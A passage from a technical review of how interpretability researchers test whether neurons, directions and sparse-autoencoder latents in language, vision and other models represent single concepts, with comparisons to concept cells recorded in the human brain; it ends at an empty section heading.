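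Some trends were also consistent across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. The word's frequency rose steadily in all four corpora for 0.8% of coordinate-word pairs and fell steadily in all four for another 0.8%. If the corpora were unrelated, we would expect about 0.06% in total, given the rates within each one. However, the words with the most trends were common ones. The frequency of "can" changed steadily along 120 of the 768 coordinates, so each of those coordinates carries some information about the word, but none is a detector for it.

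A corpus can also lack the concept altogether. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, that responds to Star Wars. The unit's top images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, don't reveal this because ImageNet has no Star Wars images, but an artificial image generated to maximise the unit's value does. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) applied the same idea to text. A corpus search suggested that one neuron responded to horse racing, but the inputs generated for it also contained words about motorbike racing.

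According to *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), neurons that make one particular next word more likely may escape these problems, because they should predict that word in any context. The top examples for each neuron in the paper came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. This is a useful check, but two parts can still share a context, such as ordinary prose.

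### Overlap between top sets

Reading one top set at a time can't show whether different dimensions respond to different inputs. To find out, we need to count the inputs that two top sets share and compare the count with the number expected by chance. If each set contains k of N inputs and the dimensions are unrelated, that number is k²/N.

If two dimensions are unrelated, their top sets of 1,000 from a million inputs will share one input on average, and none about 37% of the time. Zero overlap therefore doesn't show that two dimensions are exclusive. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 pairs, and roughly 184,000 of them would have no overlap even if all the dimensions were unrelated. With top sets of 50,000, the expected overlap is 2,500, with a standard deviation of just under 50, so an overlap of only 200 inputs would be strong evidence of exclusivity.

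Larger sets are less specific to a concept, though. A set of 50,000 is the top 5% of the corpus. If a concept occurs in only 0.1% of inputs, at most 2% of the set can contain it, and the count of shared inputs mostly reflects weak activity. Enlarging the corpus is better. With 100 million inputs, the top 0.1% is a set of 100,000, and two unrelated dimensions share 100 inputs on average.

The formula also assumes that every input is equally likely to enter a top set, but some unusual texts produce extreme values in many dimensions at once. In the BERT study's Quora corpus, the top-ten lists for the 768 coordinates have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences filled them. Random lists would contain about 7,500. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists, and two other sentences appeared in 40 and 32. These three sentences alone account for 2,816 cases of two lists sharing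 a sentence, while random lists would produce about 179 such cases in total.

On average, the coordinates of this layer shared top inputs far more often than chance predicts, which is the opposite of exclusivity. But the 1% of sentences most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places in the lists, so the excess may come from a few sentences with generally extreme values rather than from concepts that occur together. A fairer baseline would shuffle the lists while keeping the number of times each sentence appears. Lists of ten are also much too short to show that any particular pair of coordinates is exclusive. No published study seems to have tested pairs of neurons or coordinates in a language model with long enough lists, although one may exist.

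Some studies report the overlap between sets of neurons instead. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified, for each of several AI models, a set of neurons that help detect its text. It measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.073, about 24 times the chance level of 0.003. This measures the neurons that two tasks share rather than the inputs that two neurons share, but it also needs a baseline, because a small overlap can still be well above chance.

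For image networks, Bykov and colleagues developed a measure close to top-set overlap. They rescale each unit's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, divide the images into blocks, and take the unit's highest-scoring image from each block. In one experiment, they used 100 blocks of 500 images. For two units, they average both units' values over the first unit's top images, which gives a vector of two numbers. They do the same with the second unit's top images. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the distance between the units is

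√(1 − cos θ)/√2.

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 0.71 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. Vectors for unrelated units are at right angles, because each unit has its average value of 0 on the other's top images. A distance above 0.71 means at least one unit is below its average on the other's top images, which would suggest exclusivity. For rare concepts, however, the distance is almost the same whether units are exclusive or unrelated. If two on-off units are each on for 1% of images and never on together, their distance is 0.714, compared with 0.707 for unrelated units.

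Bykov and colleagues applied the measure to the outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier with one output unit for each ImageNet class. The vectors for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes were almost parallel, and those for huskies and aircraft carriers were at right angles. Some less similar classes were also close. The zebra and lionfish units had high values on each other's top images because both animals have stripes, and the units for brooms and safes shared images with watermarks. ImageNet gives each of these photographs only one label, so training on exclusive labels did not give the units exclusive top images.

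Averaging one unit's values over another unit's top images hides some of the differences among those images, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. An average of 4 could come from a value of 4 on every image, or from 8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The second pattern could arise because the unit whose top images were used is polysemantic and the two units share only one concept.

### Several concepts in one top set

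A rare concept may not appear among a polysemantic neuron's first ten examples. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) found a neuron with one common behaviour and one rare one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Examples of the common behaviour outnumbered examples of the rare one by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, ten examples drawn at random would all show the common behaviour 82% of the time, and a reader would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare one.

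Foote's method sorts such examples automatically. For each neuron, it collects up to 100 examples that activate it to at least 75% of its maximum. It multiplies each input to the neuron by its weight and groups examples whose lists of products point in similar directions. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1) and receives (3, 0) for cats and (0, 3) for cars. The products add up to 3 in both cases, but the two lists are at right angles, so cats and cars go into separate clusters. Across GPT-2 small, the median distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Without the weights, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63, so the clusters were less distinct.

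But the lists of products depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream. Rotating the example by 45 degrees turns the weights into (0, 1.41) and the inputs into (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). The neuron's value is still 3 for both inputs, but both lists are now (0, 3), so cats and cars would fall into the same cluster. Such a rotation barely affects a network's behaviour, so the number of clusters may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

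Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, cluster the texts themselves. They take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over a unit's top 1% of activations, use a separate network to convert each excerpt into numbers that reflect its meaning, and group the excerpts into five clusters. A language model then describes the 20 strongest examples in each cluster. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but its descriptions included both "indefinite articles" and numbers or time periods.

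To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the unit's values on these texts with its values on 1,000 random ones. The score, called the AUC, is the share of pairs of one matching and one random text in which the matching text has the higher value, so a useless description should score about 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five was only 0.65, close to the 0.64 for an older method that gives one description per neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best description scored 0.71 and the average over all five was 0.52, while another single-description method scored 0.55.

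Choosing the best of five descriptions after scoring them inflates the score. If all five were useless and their scores varied independently through sampling alone, the best would still score about 0.61. The results for neurons are higher, so some of the descriptions probably match, but the averages suggest that many don't. For sparse autoencoder latents, even the best descriptions scored only 0.57 and 0.54 in two models. However, the paper's formula gives no credit for ties, which lowers the scores of latents that are zero on most texts.

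PRISM gives every neuron five clusters, even a perfectly monosemantic one, so the number of clusters is not a count of concepts. Kopf and colleagues instead measure polysemanticity by how much the descriptions of the five clusters differ in meaning. On eight units, this measure broadly agreed with the ratings of seven people.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts per neuron vary. A language model writes a broad explanation of a neuron's top examples and splits it into single conditions, and an algorithm groups similar conditions. The model then rewrites each group's description several times, using feedback on how well the description predicts the neuron's values. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, while those in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the correlation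 between predicted and actual values by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Because rewriting didn't change the number of groups, this improvement doesn't confirm that the number is right.

None of these methods tests whether concepts that share a dimension rarely occur together. Foote's method and PRISM put each text into one cluster, even if it mentions both a cat and a car, and NeuronScope groups descriptions rather than texts. A proper test would detect each concept separately, count the inputs that contain both, and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

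### The top of the range and the middle

Top examples would be a better guide if concepts were always clearest at the highest values. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *SuperActivators* for directions chosen to represent particular concepts, such as joy in online comments or a person in a photograph. They compared each direction's readings on tokens with and without the concept. For photographs, the tokens are small patches of the image. The readings mostly overlapped, but a small share of the concept's tokens had far higher readings than nearly all the others. Most inputs with the concept contained at least one such token.

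Their detector reports a concept if any token in the input exceeds a threshold, which is set so that only a small share of the concept's tokens exceed it. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With directions from Llama 3.2 11B Vision, the detector scored 0.83 on a set of everyday photographs. The next best method, asking the model directly, scored 0.69. The advantage was smaller for emotions in comments (0.46 against 0.37) and almost absent on one of two sarcasm datasets (0.92 against 0.91). On the photographs and the comments, 2–10% of the concept's tokens usually exceeded the best threshold. On that sarcasm dataset, about 40% did. The best share was also higher for sparse autoencoders than for other kinds of direction.

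Strict thresholds worked best partly because the detector flags an input if any single token's reading exceeds the threshold. If an input without the concept has 100 tokens, each with an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a false alarm occurs 87% of the time. A noisy detector that checks every token therefore needs a strict threshold, even if lower readings carry some information. Averaging the readings over all tokens did worse, scoring 0.55 on the photographs, but the average also includes every part of the picture outside the object.

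A single coordinate's highest values are not always the ones that most clearly indicate a concept. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded coordinate values in several language models on texts with known classes, such as news articles about business or sport. A coordinate's values on each class formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the coordinates most active for a class, the distributions for different classes had different averages and limited overlap. The distributions overlapped much more in less active coordinates and in early layers.

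One coordinate in Llama 3.2 3B was associated with science and technology. Articles near the average value for that class were about subjects such as computer chips. Articles at the upper edge of the class's range mixed technology with business, such as a story about subscription plans for wireless internet, while those at the lower edge mixed technology with sport or world news. A coordinate associated with business had a similar arrangement, with articles about company earnings near the average and articles about business software at the upper edge.

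A simple model shows how these results can be consistent with those of Goldberg and colleagues. Suppose three equally common concepts are normally distributed along one coordinate, with means of −2, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. The middle concept accounts for 79% of inputs at a value of 0 but 12% at 2, and the highest concept accounts for 98% at 3. The top examples are therefore a good guide to the highest concept but almost never include the middle one, which is clearest near its own mean. Goldberg and colleagues chose each direction so that the concept they wanted would be at the top, whereas a concept may lie anywhere in the range of a raw coordinate.

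Counting how often a dimension is active can also miss differences in its values. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron can be active almost equally often for two languages but take clearly separate values for each. The paper therefore compares the neuron's full distribution of values for each language and measures the area where the distributions overlap.

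Haider and colleagues also tested whether these ranges matter to a model's behaviour. They tried to suppress one class by disabling the relevant coordinates, either completely or only when their values fell within that class's range. The second method did less damage to other classes, by up to 25 percentage points across models and 14 points in Llama. Part of this difference may come from changing fewer values.

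Their news dataset gives each article exactly one class, but some articles at the edges of a range plainly covered two topics. A value between the averages for business and technology could come from an article about both or from an unusual article about one of them, and the coordinate alone isn't enough to tell which. One coordinate can therefore reliably represent several concepts in separate ranges only if those concepts rarely occur in the same input.

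## Tests with labelled images, and networks for other non-text data

In some collections of photographs, people have marked which pixels show a dog, a wheel or grass. Researchers can compare a unit's activity with every marked concept across the whole collection, including images on which the unit is barely active.

Most of the image networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each unit produces a grid of values, called its activation map, which shows where the unit is active. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any function that turns an input into a single number, including directions and sparse autoencoder latents. Many of the same tests therefore apply to them.

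### Matching units to labelled regions

The best-known test of this kind first appeared in *Network Dissection* (2017). Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it in more detail. Their labelled collection covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they find the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the area above that value. They then compare this area with the area that people labelled as, say, "dog", using a score called intersection over union:

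IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas),

with each count summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest IoU.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the unit's area and the concept each cover 0.5% of all pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that only 7.7% of the unit's area shows the concept and the unit covers 7.7% of the concept. This is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but precision and recall are both low. This is partly because the method uses coarse activation maps and fixes the size of the unit's area. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that covers 0.5% can't exceed an IoU of 0.025, even if its whole area shows the concept.

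Zhou and colleagues also had people check the labels. Raters found a describable pattern in the top images of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For those 194 units, raters accepted descriptions written by other people 91% of the time and the automatic labels 71% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. The raters saw only parts of top images, so the test didn't measure how the units behave at lower activation values.

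A unit can also pass the test while responding to several concepts, because the method keeps only the best label. In GoogLeNet, a later classifier, Zhou and colleagues found one unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to both white oval shapes and jets. The first might fit a single label such as "four-legged animal", but the second is harder to describe as one concept.

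### The network's own axes and rotated ones

Before these tests existed, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) argued that single units have no special meaning. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit all had a rounded stroke at the bottom. The top images for random directions shared equally clear properties, such as a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw the same in AlexNet and concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space and not in individual units. They judged the images by eye and gave no score.

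Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea with IoU. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts the rotated units matched. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. After the team retrained the later layers, the network was still about as accurate with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

This is good evidence that AlexNet's own axes line up with concepts better than random axes do, because rotated and unrotated units are compared with the same list of concepts and so have the same chance of an accidental match. The two studies probably disagree because top images can look coherent for almost any direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found a similar effect in BERT. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the top images for a rotated direction consistently showed heads, but its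 IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

A random rotation is a weak comparison, though, because it mixes all 256 units, with typical weights of about 1/16, and so would blur any set of good detectors. Some combination of three or four units might still detect a concept better than any single unit. The count of matched concepts also measures variety more than selectivity.

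The number of matched concepts also varied with a network's design and training. Among the architectures compared, it was highest in ResNet and lowest in AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes matched more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Widening the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more matched concepts with almost the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added little. We would expect this if a shortage of units had forced some concepts to share units, but a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept.

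### Precision and recall on whole images

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Its training data had no object labels, but the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours.

Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. To test it as a detector for whole images, Bau and colleagues took its highest value in each photograph from ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. A single threshold separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images that exceed the threshold and the share of other images that don't.

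Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concluded that such units are not object detectors. They recorded the activity of units in AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed them. But the collection had 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them. The unit's activation was exactly 0 on 72 of the monarchs.

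Gale and colleagues also looked for a better threshold by maximising informedness, which is recall minus the share of images from other categories that exceed the threshold. The monarch butterfly unit scored 0.82 out of a possible 1, but they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs.

That figure mostly reflects how rare monarchs are, at 0.17% of the photographs. Suppose a threshold lets through 90% of monarchs and 8% of everything else, which also gives an informedness of 0.82. About 2% of the images above the threshold would then show monarchs, but this precision would rise to 92% if monarchs made up half of the photographs.

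The two studies disagree less about what units do than about what to call a detector. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, so the butterfly unit does better on this measure than the airplane unit. Conversely, airplanes make up only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the airplane unit makes equally frequent errors on airplanes and on other images, its precision at that rate is only about 1%. (The comparison is a little unfair to the airplane unit, because AlexNet was trained to name monarchs and VGG-16 was never trained to name airplanes.)

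How often concepts naturally occur matters when judging whether a dimension stands for one concept. Images that strongly activate the butterfly unit almost always show butterflies, but most butterfly images don't activate it that strongly. Most butterfly images activate it at least moderately, but most of the images that do so show something else. Sparse autoencoder latents can behave similarly, as the Arabic-script latent did.

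Another common measure hides this problem. Class selectivity compares a unit's average value for its best class, μ₁, with its average for all other classes, μ₀:

(μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀).

Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in one AlexNet layer scored above 0.9 for class selectivity. A unit scores 0.9 when its average activity for the class that activates it most is 19 times its average for the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, the other 999 would still account for 98% of that unit's total activity.

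Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in two versions of GoogLeNet and in VGG-16. None reached 75% precision in its top 60 images, a standard that earlier work had used for object detectors. In a separate experiment, people looked at images generated to maximise the values of AlexNet units. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the next layer. The share was 59.3% for the output units, which training assigns to single classes.

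Some networks do contain near-perfect detectors. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowers and colleagues on small networks that model short-term memory, in which some units had higher values for every word containing a particular letter than for any word without it. These units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues proposed that a network needs selective units to hold several items at once, because patterns that share units would blend together.

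This fits the theory that two concepts can safely share a dimension if they rarely occur together. An image classifier has to name only one object per photograph, so it may have less need to keep concepts on separate units. But the memory networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues note that size could explain the difference.

### Removing units

A unit may match a concept but have little effect on the network's output. Researchers measure a unit's effect by setting its value to zero on every image and seeing how the network's accuracy changes.

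Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed the network. In a network trained on digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm than removing others. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

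Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. They removed a unit that was active on beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by 0.14 points.

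For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class affected most. This explains the ImageNet results well but the CIFAR-10 results less well. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class would lower the average by 5 points, which should be easy to see.

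One difficulty is that selectivity for an output class differs from selectivity for a concept. A perfect tree detector in a scene classifier would have a class selectivity of only 0.5 if trees appeared in 90% of forest photographs and 30% of the others. A unit that was active on 1% of forest photographs and nothing else would score 1. Bau and colleagues found that the units in VGG-16 that best matched a concept tended to be important for many different scenes.

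Bau and colleagues also removed units in groups. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by guessing, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The results were similar across the 365 scenes, so the network recognises each kind of scene mainly with a small group of units.

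Selective units in a scene classifier are unlikely to be mutually exclusive in general, although some pairs may be. The concepts matched to the ski-resort units, such as snow, mountains, houses and trees, often appear in the same photograph, so accurate detectors for them must often be active together. Several concepts, including airplanes and heads, also had more than one matching unit, and two units that detect the same concept should share many of their top images.

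Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing a unit shows only what a trained network relies on, not whether the network had to learn selective units. If several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even when the information is essential. They also note that removing a selective unit doesn't always reduce performance most on the class it is selective for.

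Networks that generate images allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove units and see what disappears from the picture. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 units for doors added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky, so their effect depended on the rest of the scene. In a related network that generates kitchens, one unit predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but some pictures had windows even though this unit was inactive.

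### Units with several concepts

The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is a well-known example of polysemanticity in an image network. An earlier paper, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), described similar mixtures. Images generated to maximise one unit's value combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, whatever the starting point. This doesn't show that the two occur together in photographs, because the process can combine anything that raises the unit's value.

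The network can use other units, such as one for fur and one for wheels, to determine whether the cat-and-car unit is responding to a cat or a car. In a photograph of a cat sitting on a car, the fur and wheel units may both be active, and the shared unit's value doesn't separate the cat's contribution from the car's.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use the units in the layer below to separate a neuron's concepts. They take the neuron's 100 top images. For each image and each lower unit i, they calculate

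Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂h/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the lower unit's value, h is the neuron's value, and the last term is the rate at which h changes with aᵢ. The product estimates how much unit i contributes to the neuron. Images of cats and cars should give different lists of contributions, so an algorithm can sort them into two clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the closer one.

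In ResNet-50, the method separated one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars. It resembles Foote's method for GPT-2, but the units below a neuron in a ReLU image network have a privileged basis, so the clusters should depend less on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Clustering by contributions also did better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the picture, so for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, they varied with unrelated objects such as airplanes and boats. Dreyer and colleagues measured success with CLIP, not human judges, by checking whether it gave similar numbers to image patches within a cluster and different numbers to patches in separate clusters. Like PRISM, their method fixed the number of clusters in advance. The main experiments used two, even for a neuron that responded only to the texture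 of coral.

Like Foote's method and PRISM, PURE puts each image into a single cluster, so it doesn't test whether a neuron's concepts are mutually exclusive. Its lists of contributions could be used to test this, since a photograph of both a lipstick and a boar should have large contributions from both sets of lower units. A simpler test is to count the photographs in a labelled collection that carry both labels.

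### Blocks of dimensions in vision models

The studies above mostly concern convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016, so their results may not apply to newer models. Some researchers have also recently questioned whether a single direction is the right unit to look for. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint in which Fel and colleagues studied three vision models: InceptionV1, DINOv3 (which turns images into general-purpose lists of numbers) and SDXL (which generates images). Fel and colleagues reconstructed each model's activations from a few active blocks at a time, each spanning several dimensions. Measured by description length, the blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. Moving the activations within a block also changed the images SDXL generated.

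The angle of an object shows why a concept may need a block of dimensions. Suppose a network represents the angle θ with two dimensions, cos θ and sin θ. Neither identifies the angle alone (cos θ, for example, is 0 at both 90 and 270 degrees), but together they do. If all angles are equally common, the two dimensions are uncorrelated, yet they are not independent because their squares always add up to 1. Calling either dimension polysemantic would be misleading, since both represent the same concept. However, the blocks are learned from activations, so finding them doesn't show whether they line up with particular neurons.

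A direction that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to control it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Cassano and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders for image generators. The latents located a concept in the picture, but multiplying them by negative numbers to erase it left visible faults in 43–61% of images, compared with 1–2% for unmodified generators. When the researchers used one autoencoder's latents only to find the affected patches and then replaced those patches, the rate fell from 57% to 16%.

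### Forecasts, cells and other data

There is less evidence from networks for other kinds of data, and most of it concerns sparse autoencoder latents instead of single neurons. Shi and colleagues summarise a preprint by Yıldırım (2026) on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series of numbers. Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of its MLP neurons. Large parts of the wider autoencoders were never active, and widening them changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average. A wider autoencoder should have found more features if the MLP layer stored many more features than it had neurons. Changing the values of the strongest latents also barely affected the forecasts.

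Yıldırım concludes that this model doesn't need superposition to forecast well. The result covers only one layer of one model, and it could also arise because the layer has little effect on the forecasts or because the autoencoder missed features that the layer stores. Even without superposition, the layer's neurons might not be monosemantic.

Biological databases provide an outside check on a latent's description. Kendiukhov (2026), also summarised by Shi and colleagues, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. The autoencoders had 82,525 latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of the latents matched database entries, depending on the model and layer.

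Kendiukhov then compared the latents with experiments that reduced the activity of genes for 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that control other genes. Only 3 of the 48 (6%) produced a response in the latents that was specific to the targeted factor. The gap may exist because genes under common control tend to become more or less active together, so a latent may match a database entry by tracking the whole group without representing the factor that controls it. A match with a database is therefore weak evidence that a latent detects a particular biological cause.

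In the same study, 99.8% of the latents did not appear among the leading singular vectors, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of superposition, but it could happen even if the features' directions did not overlap. If two features have perpendicular directions and equal variance but are correlated, the singular vectors lie halfway between those directions and match neither.

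Latents have also been hard to match with known variables in physics. According to Shi and colleagues, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found over 20,000 latents in one layer of a model that simulates fluids. Some recurred across simulations of similar flows, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond to the components physicists normally use to describe such flows. This result doesn't show that the latents are polysemantic, because they may represent something useful that has no standard name.

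Correlated concepts are a particular problem in medical data. According to Shi and colleagues, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) studied three transformers trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They changed latents associated with one clinical concept and measured the effect on others. Some concepts could be changed separately, but suppressing either age or disease also affected the other. If age and disease often occur together in the recordings, training may have done little to make the models represent them separately.

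## Recordings from single neurons in the human brain

A neuron in the brain is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells. Its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, corresponds to an activation. Like the output of a ReLU neuron, a firing rate can't be negative, although it can fall below the cell's resting rate. Each cell is a separate physical object, so using one axis per cell isn't arbitrary in the way that the choice of axes in a residual stream is.

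Most of the recordings discussed here come from people with epilepsy that medication doesn't control. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and researchers can add fine wires at the tips that record single neurons. The patients are awake, so they can look at pictures or listen to stories during the recording. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews results from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for remembering events.

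One wire often picks up spikes from several cells, and software sorts the spikes by their shape. Spikes that clearly come from one cell are called a single unit, and spikes that the software can't separate are called a multi-unit. A multi-unit can look polysemantic even if every cell in it is selective, because neighbouring cells in this region usually respond to unrelated things.

### What a hundred pictures can show

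In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures, ten times each. The pictures showed ten objects from each of ten categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. Of the 4,917 units they recorded, 2,009 were single units, and 785 responded to at least one picture. Among the responsive units, the share that responded to only one picture was 57% in the hippocampus, 43% in the amygdala and 35% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area.

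A cell that responds to one picture in a hundred may still respond to many other concepts. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 concepts and a cell responds to 200 of them, or 1%, chosen at random. If the test covers 100 random concepts, the probabilities are

no response: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%,

exactly one response: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 37%,

two or more responses: 26%.

The count excludes cells with no response, and 58% of the remaining cells respond to exactly one picture. Reber and colleagues found almost the same share in the hippocampus, although every cell in the example responds to 200 unrelated concepts.

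The real cells can't all be like this, because 63% of them would then have responded to at least one picture, and only 16% did. If all cells responded to the same smaller share of concepts, about 0.17%, then 16% would respond to at least one picture, but 92% of those would respond to only one. No region came close to 92%. Some cells must therefore respond to more concepts than others, or the concepts that activate a cell must be related, so that a test with ten birds is likely to include several that activate the same cell. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) cites an estimate by Waydo and colleagues that a concept cell responds to between 0.2% and 1% of concepts, which is 40 to 200 concepts for someone who knows 20,000.

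### Concept cells

Reber and colleagues used only one picture of each object, so a unit might have responded to the object or to some detail of the photograph. Other experiments vary the picture. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and report that such cells, which they call concept cells, can also respond to a person's written and spoken name. A response to both a face and a spoken name is better evidence of a concept than ten similar top images, because the two inputs share almost nothing except the person they refer to.

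Some concept cells respond to more than one concept. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the series *Friends*, but not to other cast members. Another cell responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!* A third responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute these pairs to associations that the patients formed through experience. The examples alone are weak evidence for this, because one could find some link between many pairs of famous people.

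A competing explanation is that these cells respond to visual features that several faces share. A 2025 study by Cao and colleagues supports this view, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that it showed each face only once and counted any firing rate two standard deviations above baseline as a response. If firing rates were normally distributed, about two faces in a hundred would pass that threshold by chance. The study's cells that responded to a single identity did so after 438 milliseconds, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider too late for visual perception. Their criticisms are reasonable, but Quian Quiroga led much of the original work on concept cells and so has a stake in the dispute.

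Counting responses also discards information. Reber and colleagues described each picture by a list of the changes in each unit's firing rate, then correlated the lists. Pictures from the same category had more similar lists than pictures from different categories. In the hippocampus and amygdala, an algorithm that grouped pictures by the similarity of their lists almost exactly recovered the ten categories. Four measures of visual similarity did not produce these groups.

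The similarity within categories remained when the researchers kept only the units that had failed the response test for every picture. Small changes in these units' firing rates still carry some information about categories. A cell that responds strongly to one bird might therefore also respond slightly to other birds, and a list of only its strong responses would make it look more selective than it is.

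### Word meanings during speech

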